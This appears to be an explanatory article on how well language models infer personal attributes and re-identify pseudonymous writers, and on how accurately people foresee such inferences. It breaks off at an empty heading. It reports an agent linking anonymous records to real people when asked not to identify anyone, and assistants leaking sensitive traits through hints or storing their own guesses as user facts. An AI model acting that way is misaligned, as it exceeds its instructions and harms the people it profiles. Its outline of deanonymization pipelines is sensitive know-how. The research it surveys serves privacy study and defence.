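# How well people judge what AI systems can infer, and what their errors mean for oversight

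## What inference is, and who has to judge it

Attribute inference means working out a personal characteristic, such as age, income, occupation or health, from data that do not state it. Researchers trained statistical programs to do this long before chatbots existed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it without special training, often from a line or two of ordinary writing.

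*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a survey on how well people foresee such inferences. A forum commenter writes that turning 30 was no great trouble, and that if anything "folks respected me driving them around more". The comment doesn't name a job, but a language model can infer from it that the writer drives a taxi. One participant tried to remove the clue by writing about giving people rides instead, but the occupation was just as easy to infer. ChatGPT's rewrite, in which people respect the writer more "when interacting with them", blocked the inference.

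The taxi driver is fictional. The comment comes from SynthPAI, a collection of more than 7,800 artificial forum comments described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built it so that researchers would not have to expose real people. A language model wrote profiles with eight attributes each, and other models then posted in character, under instructions not to reveal those attributes explicitly. Human reviewers checked what each comment gave away. We can call "taxi driver" correct only because that occupation is in the profile. The comment's wording would also fit a chauffeur or the one friend with a car. Researchers call such an independently known answer the ground truth, and without it they cannot score either a system's inference or a person's prediction of that inference.

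### Stated, stored and concluded

In the comment, the writer states an age, or at least a lower limit on it, but leaves readers to work out the job. Many AI products also keep a memory of earlier conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stated facts, memories and inferences by describing two steps. First, a system extracts explicit facts from a user's messages, which products usually call memories. It then derives further attributes from those facts, and only these attributes count as inferences.

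Their example is a user called Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her draft a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has stated that she has a manager and wants time off sick. A system with a memory might store that she asked for help with a sick-leave note. A model could plausibly infer something about her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and what illness she has, though she mentioned none of these. In a fuller version, the user also says she woke up with a fever again and offers to send a client handoff that night. From this, Monteiro and colleagues' software infers a possible ongoing health problem and, with 78% confidence, that the user feels pressure to work while ill.

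An inference is a conclusion that a system draws about something nobody told it. (Engineers also use the word for running a trained model.) Some privacy research uses a looser definition. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which brought the subject to wide attention, had models "extract and infer" attributes from forum posts, so a model could succeed by either reading off a stated fact or deducing an unstated one. Anyone comparing accuracy figures between studies has to check which definition each study used.

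Products also make it harder to distinguish recall from inference. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mainly when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes the successor, a background process that synthesises information from many past chats, including things the user never asked it to keep. This synthesis can include inference as well as recall, and a user reading the result may not be able to tell a fact they supplied from one the system worked out. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary is high-level and may omit details, according to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

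An assistant can even store its own guesses about a user in memory as facts. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes drawn from US census data, in 80 sessions with an assistant. In one exchange, a user mentions changing shifts. The assistant records this and takes it for granted in a later session, where the user confirms it and adds a detail, which is also recorded. The model that summarised each session was told to record only what the user said, but its summaries included values that the assistant had introduced and the user had not corrected. Correcting a wrong guess disclosed the right answer, and declining to discuss an attribute shifted later predictions towards the more sensitive values. A language model played the users in the main experiment, but in a pilot with eight people, memory also tended to increase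 what the record revealed.

Other conclusions are never listed where anyone could check them. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of the demographic guesses that models make from users' questions, warns of hidden profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of. It is less certain how far models form an internal picture of the user. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that researchers can decode a user's gender, race and class from a model's internal activity. In 2024 Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from one model's internal activity with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that simple counts of words and letter sequences do about as well without a language model. High accuracy may therefore reflect only the user's wording. Intervening on the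 internal state is a better test. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to alter a model's estimate of its user, and reports that these estimates govern when the model refuses a request.

### Why a few words are enough

The explanation is older than language models. *Intuitions, Analytics, and Killing Ants* (Warshaw, Taft and Woodruff, 2016) explains that a company with data on people who shared characteristics A, B, C and D can learn how A relates to the other three, then predict A for someone who shared only B, C and D. By 2016, researchers had used this method to infer gender from film ratings and religion from search queries. Withholding a fact gives a person limited protection, because the pattern comes from other people who shared it.

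Language models apply patterns learned from an enormous body of text. Staab and colleagues describe a commenter who complains of getting stuck at an intersection, waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. A local reader would have done the same, but the model has the equivalent of local knowledge for a great many places and trades.

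A little arithmetic shows both the power of this and its limits. Suppose that one commenter in 500 drives a taxi, and that taxi drivers write remarks like the one about driving people around 200 times as often as everybody else. (Both figures are made up.) Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio:

odds after the remark = (1/499) × 200 ≈ 0.4, a probability of about 29%.

"Taxi driver" could still be the best single guess, since every other job may be less likely, but it would be wrong more often than right. Suppose the same person also complains about airport queues, and taxi drivers do that 20 times as often as other people. If the two clues are independent, the odds rise to about 8 to 1, or 89%. A language model may not calculate this way, but the logic explains why individually harmless remarks can add up to a confident conclusion. It also explains why inferences go wrong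 for people who are unusual for their group.

None of this requires the model to have been trained on data about the person. Memorisation, where a model repeats text from its training data, threatens only people whose data was used in training. Staab and colleagues stress that inference can happen with any text given to the model. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) distinguishes membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, from data extraction, which recovers memorised content, and attribute inference, which targets properties that nobody explicitly disclosed. Removing a person's records from the training data addresses the first two but does little to prevent attribute inference.

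Attribute inference can lead to re-identification, which means finding out which real person is behind anonymous or pseudonymous data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages: an investigator builds a profile of the unknown person from their posts, then matches it to a known identity. The profile can be short. The paper cites Latanya Sweeney's earlier finding that zip code, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. An attribute that seems trivial on its own, such as the Melbourne commute, may be the detail that rules out everyone but one person.

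### Three groups who have to guess

People rarely see an inference being made, so they act on beliefs about what is possible. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system operates and what it can do. Some users, for instance, think of a chatbot as a search engine or a database, which would mean it only returns stored facts and draws no conclusions. Warshaw and colleagues introduced the term "inference literacy" for the accuracy of a person's beliefs about what can be inferred from data, and how. Someone with a crude idea of how inference works may still guess correctly what can be inferred, such as their job from a comment, and Warshaw and colleagues note that useful behaviour can arise from incorrect beliefs.

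Users rely on their beliefs about what a system can infer whenever they decide what to type, post or let a service keep. If they underestimate the system, they reveal things they meant to keep private and consent to more than they realise. If they overestimate it, they withhold details that would have got them a better answer, or stop taking care because they think everything is already known. They can also misjudge how much an inference costs. Lermen and colleagues argue that users of pseudonymous accounts reasonably assumed that unmasking them would take a skilled investigator too much effort. Language models mostly use the same signals an investigator would notice, but the researchers' search agent cost only one to four dollars per profile to run.

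Testers inside and outside companies decide which abilities to look for before and after a system's release. If they underestimate what the system can infer, they leave a harmful inference out of the tests, and the system passes. Testers who overestimate it spend limited testing time on inferences the system cannot make, and may hold up a harmless product.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching an AI assistant's replies for telltale words can miss replies that still reveal sensitive information. The researchers gave assistants a memory containing a sensitive fact about the user, then had them answer routine messages. An assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, and the travel coordinator could infer the diabetes without being told. When instructed to protect privacy, three of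 the five models tested named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but a second model that read only the incoming message and the reply could infer it in 16% to 25%. A case counted as inferred if the second model identified the attribute within three guesses from any of five sampled replies. The reported figures subtract how often it named the attribute when the memory held no sensitive records. Part of the gap between naming and inference comes from a narrow definition of naming. The word list for diabetes includes "diabetic" but not "insulin", so a reply about carrying insulin counts as a hint, and a search for the listed words would miss it.

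The public and its regulators decide what to restrict, and the law already requires them to judge what can be inferred. Yukhymenko and colleagues quote a US Department of Labor definition under which information is personally identifiable if it permits someone's identity "to be reasonably inferred by either direct or indirect means". Whether someone applies that definition to a forum comment depends on what they think a model can infer. Regulators who underestimate inference will write rules that cover names and account numbers but not indirect clues, such as a mention of a hook turn. Those who overestimate it may forbid useful services over a risk that does not exist, or rely on inferences that are too inaccurate for their purpose.

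ChatGPT's age prediction shows the risks of that reliance. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026 to identify accounts that probably belong to people under 18 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals may include the general topics a user discusses and the times of day they are active, and the prediction can place an account under teenage protections even if its owner gave an adult date of birth. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is not perfect, and an adult misjudged as a teenager has to supply a live selfie or a government identity document to have the protections lifted. A regulator who accepts such a system as a safeguard for children also accepts that it will misjudge some adults as children and some children as adults.

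Users, testers and regulators need different kinds of accuracy. Users need to distinguish revealing comments from harmless ones so that they can choose which to post. A user who believes that every comment reveals everything will never be surprised by an inference, but that belief does not help with the choice. Testers can tolerate many false suspicions, because testing will correct them, but a single dangerous ability that nobody suspected is a serious problem for them. Regulators need to know how often a system succeeds across a whole population, which they cannot learn from one striking example.

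It is not yet clear how large people's errors are, or whether people mostly overestimate or underestimate what AI can infer. Systematic underestimation is only a hypothesis so far, and Wang and colleagues found both missed inferences and false alarms in the same survey. The practical question is which of the safeguards of consent, testing and public rules work only if those errors are small.

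## Finding out what a system can infer

To show that a user, tester or regulator has misjudged what a system can do, researchers first have to measure what it can do. Their method is much the same for all kinds of data. They choose material, such as forum posts, photographs, voice recordings or phone logs, and the attributes they want to test. They establish the true answers independently and decide what would count as a poor result. Then they get the best performance they can from the system and count its right and wrong answers. A choice at any of these steps can change the result substantially, so anyone who uses a published figure to score people's beliefs needs to know how the researchers produced it.

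### Setting up the test

The hardest part of testing what a system can infer is getting true answers to check its guesses against. People who write under a pseudonym have good reason not to confirm who they are, and researchers who unmasked them to check a guess would cause the harm they were studying. Photographs are easier because many include the coordinates of where they were taken. For text, researchers rely on substitutes. Staab and colleagues labelled real Reddit profiles by reading them, and Yukhymenko and colleagues invented the writers. Lermen and colleagues used accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After a language model removed the names, links and handles, the researchers tested whether a system could match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages. They also split individual Reddit histories in two and tested whether a system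 could match the halves.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a language model to write 822 artificial interviews around public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work. The linked accounts and the interviews give dependable answers, but about people who were not trying to hide.

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline, which can be chance, a human investigator or an older method. A random guess gets a person's sex right about half the time but almost never their home town. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, on a problem that two computer scientists had solved with hand-built software in 2008. The task was to find one Netflix customer among many from a few of their film ratings,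 with some of the stars and dates slightly wrong. With eight ratings and a pool of 1,000 customers, the old method found 98% to 99% of the targets, and GPT-5 found 99%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2%, Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, and the old method found 56.0% to 60.2%, depending on its settings. A researcher who tested only with eight ratings would have concluded that language models add almost nothing.

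Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, asked GPT-5-mini where people had taken 525 ordinary outdoor photographs. With a plain question, it placed about 8% of them within a kilometre of the true location. Web search raised that to 11%. When the researchers also told it to list the visual clues first and then narrow the location down from country to street, it reached 17%. *GEO-Detective* (2025) reports that a system giving a model extra tools for the same task cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not try hard enough, a problem known as poor elicitation.

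Finally, a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the system declined to answer. In one of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, an agent with web search tried to name 338 Hacker News users from stripped-down profiles. It offered 251 names, and 226 were right. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 226/251, or 90%. Its recall, the share of all targets it got right, was 226/338, or 67%. Requiring more certainty before naming anyone usually raises precision and lowers recall, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

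### Attributes from text

Staab and colleagues introduced the method that later studies followed in 2023. They drew 520 Reddit profiles at random, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments to label eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They recorded how sure they were of each label and how hard it had been to work out, and kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". Nine models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone.

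GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). Its top-1 accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Its 86.2% for location is arguably more impressive than its score for sex, because it had to name the place rather than choose from a short list.

The labels came from readers, not the writers, so 85.5% measures agreement with careful people who felt sure of their answers. The test leaves out anything that a model could infer but the readers could not, and it counts a mistake that both made as a success. The figure also includes attributes that the comments more or less stated, since about a quarter of the original labels (311 of 1,184) were at the easiest of five levels of difficulty. A second test is a better guide to inference in the strict sense, because a commercial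 tool first deleted every place name, organisation, date and number it could detect. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86%, but it still inferred about 55% of locations from clues such as regional slang.

Staab and colleagues described GPT-4 as close to human performance, at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed. The human readers had the advantage of using search engines and seeing which forum each comment came from. Later results are higher. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four specialised agents that extracted attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on artificial profiles that combined text and images, and found that they clearly beat human investigators on accuracy and speed. These studies used different data and scoring methods, so the difference between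 85.5% and 92% does not measure two years of progress. Scores this high also leave little room for improvement, and much of the newer work tests whether a system can go on to name the person.

### How few clues it takes

A single attribute rarely identifies a person. In information theory, bits measure how much each attribute narrows the set of possible people. An attribute shared by a fraction *p* of people carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one that halves the set carries one bit. Identifying one person among about 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits.

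Suppose a writer's posts suggest that he is a 30-year-old man who drives a taxi in Melbourne and follows Australian rules football. About 5 million people live in Melbourne, or one in 1,600 people worldwide. The other shares below are made up.

| Clue | Share of all people | Bits if independent | Share of those who fit the clues above | Bits actually added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne | 1 in 1,600 | 10.6 | 1 in 1,600 | 10.6 |
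| Follows Australian rules football | 1 in 800 | 9.6 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Drives a taxi | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 1 in 250 | 8.0 |
| Is a man | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 19 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Is 30 years old | 1 in 60 | 5.9 | 1 in 50 | 5.6 |
| **Total** | | **about 36** | | **about 25** |

If the clues were independent, we would expect only about 0.1 people in the world to fit all five by chance, so anyone who did fit would almost certainly be the writer. But the clues are correlated. Half of Melbourne follows the football, and nearly all the taxi drivers are men, so learning that the writer is a man who follows the football adds about one bit instead of more than ten. The true total of 25 bits leaves roughly 190 people. An investigator who treated the clues as independent would confidently name the first match and would probably be wrong. Identifying the writer would take another 7.6 bits, and the day and month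 of the writer's birthday would supply 8.5.

The same arithmetic fits Sweeney's finding about zip code, birth date and gender. Identifying one American took about 28 bits at the time. A full birth date and a zip code carry up to about 15 bits each, and gender carries one. For most people, the total is a few bits more than needed, but not for those in zip codes with many residents.

The calculation assumes that every clue is correct. If a system gets each attribute right 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Requiring a perfect match would therefore miss many people, but a system that tolerates contradictions has to judge which to ignore. When Wen and Li planted false details in some of the interviews, several models attributed the contradictions to transcript errors and kept the right name.

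### From clues to a name

Lermen and colleagues divide the work of re-identification into four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify them, such as their demographics, interests and details they let slip.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar summaries close together, and retrieves the closest candidates from a large pool.
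3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the likeliest, or none of them.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each proposed match a confidence score, so that an investigator can set a threshold and discard everything below it.

Their main test began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For a baseline, the researchers adapted the software from the Netflix puzzle, which compares lists of attributes and gives more weight to rare ones. They report recall at fixed levels of precision:

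| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the complete system correctly matched about 445 of the 987 people and got four or five wrong. The old method correctly matched only about one. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, or about 50, but its scores didn't reliably distinguish those 50 from the rest, so an investigator who wanted to be nearly certain had to discard almost all of them. Search alone had a milder version of this problem, with recall falling from 26.3% to 4.4% as the required precision rose. Extra reasoning effort made no real difference at 90% precision but helped a good deal at 99%, which suggests that it mainly helps by weeding out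 doubtful matches.

The table doesn't separate the third stage from the fourth, because the rows with reasoning also use the language model's own confidence score. The split Reddit histories help separate them. In that test, ranking the proposed matches by comparing them with one another improved recall at every level of precision, and the full system re-identified a third of users at 99% precision. Another experiment held extraction constant by giving the old and new methods identical film reviews, which a language model had extracted from Reddit posts. Recall at 99% precision was 0% for the old method and 2.8% for the new, so good extraction was not enough without better matching. The low figure also reflects how much recall depends on the material. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had a single film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

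Wen and Li's test was harder in one respect, because their systems had to search the open web without a list of candidates. The five best of 15 configurations each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people behind the 822 interviews. Search was the bottleneck, since even the best searcher found the right name for only 53% of interviews. When the right name did appear in the results, the systems identified the person 91% of the time.

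For the six strongest configurations with web search, keeping only the answers that the model rated as high or very high confidence again raised precision, from 18–45% to 89–97%. This did not hold for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence as "high" and 97% of the time when it rated it as "very high".

Even without web access, three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people, presumably by drawing partly on what they had memorised in training. A test built on people with public web pages therefore overstates the risk to everyone else.

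### Places from photographs

Guesses about where a photograph was taken can be scored more cleanly, because the error is a distance. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent general-purpose models in October and November 2026, using one plain prompt. It used 4,536 photographs from Flickr and 5,000 street-level pictures from a public mapping collection. Shi and colleagues left out famous landmarks, but gave their models web search and step-by-step instructions.

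| Photographs and model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr, Gemini-3.8-Flash (Jiang and colleagues) | 24% | 41% | 55% | 82% |
| Flickr, GPT-6.1-Sol | 17% | 29% | 40% | 71% |
| Street-level, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 7% | 16% | 37% | 85% |
| Street-level, GPT-6.1-Sol | 6% | 12% | 27% | 77% |
| No landmarks, Gemini-3-Flash (Shi and colleagues) | 26% | 58% | 79% | 95% |
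| No landmarks, GPT-5-mini | 17% | 48% | 67% | 87% |

The older models at the bottom do better than the newer ones at the top. This must come from the choice of pictures and the prompting, since newer models are unlikely to be worse. Averages can also mislead. Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km, because most of its guesses were close and a few landed on the wrong continent. Studies also define "city-level" differently. Shi and colleagues count a guess within 25 km, while *VeilLens* (2026) sets the limit at 10 km.

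Jiang and colleagues also found ways in which a model can score well without working out the place. Of the 5,000 street-level images, 274 (5.5%) have readable coordinates printed on them, so reading these could account for most of the 7% that Gemini-3.8-Flash placed within a kilometre. A more serious flaw affects tests of specialised software, which learns from or searches through a reference collection of photographs. In four of the five benchmarks they examined, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers who also appeared in that collection. When the researchers retrained one leading system, PLONK, on a collection with no photographers in common, the share of images it placed in the right country fell from 73% to 47%. Removing the same number of images at random barely changed the result, so PLONK had partly been recognising the photographers' cameras and habits. Gemini-3.8-Flash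 uses no reference collection, so its score stayed at 66% on a smaller sample of the same images, and it moved from fourth place to first. Anyone who trusted the old ranking would have thought that a general chatbot threatened privacy less than specialised software did.

Whether models beat people at working out where a picture was taken depends on which people they are compared with. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports a median error of 5 km for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 996 km for its human reference. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with much stronger players, using 42 rounds from the world finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street scene is. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 23 models, averaged 4,352 points, or about 207 km.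 The conditions were not equal, since the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Users are still right to believe that the world's best players can beat these models, but probably wrong if they expect to do so themselves.

### Outside the laboratory

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for real life. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page care less about anonymity than most, and may leave more clues even after a language model has removed the obvious ones. Wen and Li's results suggest that the gap can be large. Their best systems named 48% of the people behind the artificial interviews, but they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%) among 1,250 real anonymised interviews. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they used a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, for the direct attempts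 on the real interviews, and didn't have the true identities, so they could count only the matches they confirmed. The real rate may well be higher than 3.4%, but nothing in the study suggests that it is close to 48%.

Precision should hold up better, according to Lermen and colleagues, because a cautious system has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average profile than about the ones in the test. That is plausible as far as the rate of wrong guesses goes. But precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all, and in the LinkedIn test every one of them had an account in the pool. The researchers give a formula for the general case:

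precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Of those targets, *T* is the share the system matches correctly, and *W* is the share it matches with the wrong person. *F* is the share of targets without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. With made-up values of 45% for *T* and 0.5% for both *W* and *F*, precision is 99% if every target has a match. If only one in 100 does, the same system's precision drops to 47%, which means more than half of the matches it reports are wrong.

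An investigator can respond by raising the confidence threshold, so some risk remains in realistic conditions, though it is smaller. On the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues found that their method still had a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

Most of these tests also measure what a system can infer when told to try, so finding out what it infers unprompted takes a separate test. Ko and colleagues gave agents two sets of records, one anonymous and one with names, and asked for an analysis that did not involve identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked for the identity outright, GPT-5 found it in 19 of 20. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares four small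 models' answers about where photographs were taken with human judgements of how much detail each picture warranted. The models gave too much detail in 23% to 44% of their valid answers and too little in 9% to 41%.

A system's failure to answer is also weak evidence that it can't infer the answer. On a set of 80 locations in Mao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points because it often replied that it did not know, which scored zero. On the locations it did answer, it averaged 4,324, slightly more than GPT-5.4, which answered all 80. GPT-5.2 may have answered the easier ones, but a tester who looked only at the overall score would badly underestimate what it can do when it answers.

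For these reasons, and because models keep improving, a carefully measured ability is best read as a minimum for next year's systems. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one system had solved, Wen and Li report scores of 42% for GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, and 95% for GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, at its highest reasoning setting. Part of that difference comes from comparing a small model with a more powerful one. Measurement has to be careful because overlapping photographers or printed coordinates can push a score above the real ability, and such a score can't be treated as a minimum.

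Posts and photographs stay online while the models change. A judgment in April 2025 that an interview revealed nothing may have been right for the systems available then but wrong 15 months later. A survey of people's expectations therefore has to specify the model and date used to score their answers.

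## Measuring how far users' expectations are off

Once researchers know what a system can infer, they can compare that with what people expect. They have done this in three ways. Some tell people about an inference and ask whether they already knew it was possible. Others show people inferences about themselves and record how surprised they are. The most direct method is to ask people to predict which inferences a system can make, then score the predictions against known answers.

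Only a prediction test can identify people who expect too much of AI. Someone who believes that AI can infer everything will truthfully say they already knew about any inference that researchers describe, and won't be surprised by a correct one about themselves. Both reactions look like good judgement only because the researchers chose inferences that succeed. A prediction test also includes attributes that the system can't infer, and this person would wrongly predict that it can infer them.

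### Asking people what they already knew

The main evidence that people underestimate what AI systems can infer comes from a survey about voice recordings. In *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022) surveyed 683 UK adults in June 2020. A market research firm recruited the participants to match the population aged 18 to 69 by age and gender. Participants watched a video under two minutes long that explained that software can infer personal information from how people speak as well as from what they say. The researchers then asked participants how aware they had been that each kind of inference was possible.

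Averaged over eight kinds of inference, 50.0% of participants had been "not at all" aware that a recording could reveal such information and 17.6% had been "slightly" aware, for a total of 67.6%. Awareness varied widely by the kind of inference. While 48.2% had been at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal a speaker's gender and age, only 18.7% had been for physical and mental health. Awareness of inferences about temporary states, such as mood, tiredness and drunkenness, fell between these figures. Asked a separate question, 42.5% said they had never consciously thought about inferences from speech, and 28.4% said they had rarely done so.

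Younger and better-educated people reported slightly more awareness, but personal characteristics explained only 15% to 20% of the variation between participants. Even people with professional experience in computing often reported little awareness.

Participants had to recall what they knew before the video, and people who have just learned something tend to feel that they knew it all along. This hindsight bias would inflate reported awareness, as would a wish to seem knowledgeable about technology. If these were the only biases, real awareness would be even lower than the survey suggests.

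Other features of the survey could have skewed the answers in the opposite direction. It opened with questions about privacy, which primes people to think about risks, and then presented the inferences as something worth explaining. Participants may have sensed that the researchers expected surprise and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Kröger and colleagues tried to limit this with a neutral video and anonymous answers, but accept that they can't rule it out.

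A survey can easily create the opinions it records. After the video, 38.4% of participants thought that companies commonly draw such inferences, 12.6% thought it uncommon, and nearly all the rest were undecided. So about 51% had an opinion, although 71% had rarely or never thought about the subject before. At least 22% of the sample must be in both groups, and these people probably formed their view during the survey.

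The answers about gender and age are also odd. Roughly half the participants said they had been at most slightly aware that a recording can reveal these things, yet anyone who has taken a call from a stranger has probably guessed both. These participants had probably never imagined a company doing the same, since it's unlikely that so many of them thought software couldn't. The question therefore seems to measure partly whether people had thought of an inference before, and someone who hasn't may still judge it correctly when asked.

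Finally, the survey asked only about inferences that the researchers considered possible, based on published experiments. In some of these experiments, software estimated speakers' ages to within 4.7 years on average and detected intoxication with up to 91% accuracy. Kröger and colleagues note that such results come from particular groups of people, often in laboratory conditions, though they also argue that large companies can probably do better than the published research. Some participants doubted that the inferences were feasible at all. The researchers treated this as a misconception, but the doubt might be reasonable when the recording is of one person speaking into a cheap phone in a noisy kitchen.

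The survey is good evidence that most people had not considered what their voices might reveal, but weaker evidence of how accurate they would have expected the inferences to be. Mixing a few invented inferences in with the real ones would have shown how many people claim to have known about things that no software can do.

### Recording surprise

An advantage of measuring surprise is that people react to a real inference about themselves and don't have to imagine one. Monteiro and colleagues ran their software on the chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the software added the most sensitive of the others. Participants rated 215 inferences in total for how surprising, accurate and intrusive each one was, and how comfortable they felt about it.

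One woman responded to an inference that she might be socially isolated by saying, "Oh, my God, it knows. Obviously." The researchers took this to mean that she hadn't expected the system to infer this from her earlier conversations. But her last word also shows how quickly an unexpected inference can come to seem obvious. Participants browsed the inferences for about 15 minutes before rating any, so some of their surprise may already have faded.

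An inference may also surprise someone because it is wrong. Participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate and 7.0% as neither accurate nor inaccurate, which leaves about 16% that they considered wrong. If a chatbot concludes that a childless man has two daughters, his surprise doesn't show whether he underestimates the chatbot. To measure underestimation, researchers would have to count only surprise at correct inferences.

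Even then, participants may be surprised by something other than the inference itself. When they explained what had felt unexpected, some mentioned how the system had combined separate conversations, how long it would keep its conclusions, or what other companies might do with them. For example, a person can expect a chatbot to work out their job and still be surprised to find that conclusion stored in a list.

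The proportion of surprising inferences is also hard to interpret, because neither the participants nor the software chose the inferences at random, and a different selection would have changed the numbers. Participants rated 23 of the 215 inferences as both surprising and intrusive, and gave 82 the lowest ratings on both counts. The sample was also small, and the participants were unusually familiar with AI, rating their own familiarity 4.3 out of 5 on average.

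In a larger study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 people how surprised they were by inferences from their own phones. They warn that participants may have exaggerated their privacy concerns to suit the researchers, the same difficulty with demand effects that the voice survey had.

### Asking for predictions

Wang and colleagues asked people to commit to a judgment before seeing the answer. They recruited 240 US adults online in June and July 2025 and chose 32 comments from SynthPAI, a collection of artificial forum posts, with four comments for each of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. According to the dataset, a reader could infer only one of these attributes from each comment.

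Each participant read four comments, imagined having typed them to a chatbot, and rated how likely the chatbot was to work out each of the eight attributes. The researchers counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no. They counted "neutral" as wrong whether the correct answer was yes or no. Participants didn't know that only one attribute per comment was supposed to be inferable, and the instructions allowed them to mark all eight as very unlikely.

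When an attribute was inferable, the share of participants who said yes ranged from 21% for occupation to 67% for location. Relationship status was also above 60%, and the other five were between 42% and 50%. Someone choosing at random from the five possible answers would have said yes 40% of the time.

Participants also marked attributes as inferable that were not, according to the dataset, between 5% and 57% of the time, depending on the combination of attributes. For example, when the correct answer was place of birth, the most common wrong answer was location. The two overlap, but participants were less likely to make the reverse mistake of marking place of birth when the correct answer was location.

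On average, participants spotted the inferable attribute in 48% of comments. 8% spotted it in all four of their comments, and 14% missed it every time. If everyone had the same 48% chance with each comment, those figures would be about 5% and 7%. The wider spread suggests that participants differ, either in skill or in how readily they say yes.

Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant link between these differences and how often people used language models, or their age, gender or education (p-values between 0.31 and 0.84). The survey could have missed small effects, and it included few people with little formal education. About 74% of participants had at least a four-year degree.

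The figures for single attributes are less certain than the overall average. About 120 people judged each attribute when it was the correct answer, which is a reasonable number, but they judged only four comments between them. If the researchers had replaced one typical occupation comment with one whose clue 80% of people could spot, the figure for occupation would have risen from 21% to about 36%. The 21% figure is therefore weak evidence that people generally miss clues about their jobs.

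In 2026, Wang and colleagues changed "Estimate" to "Perceive" in the paper's title, but the abstract reports the same sample and main results.

### Misses and false alarms together

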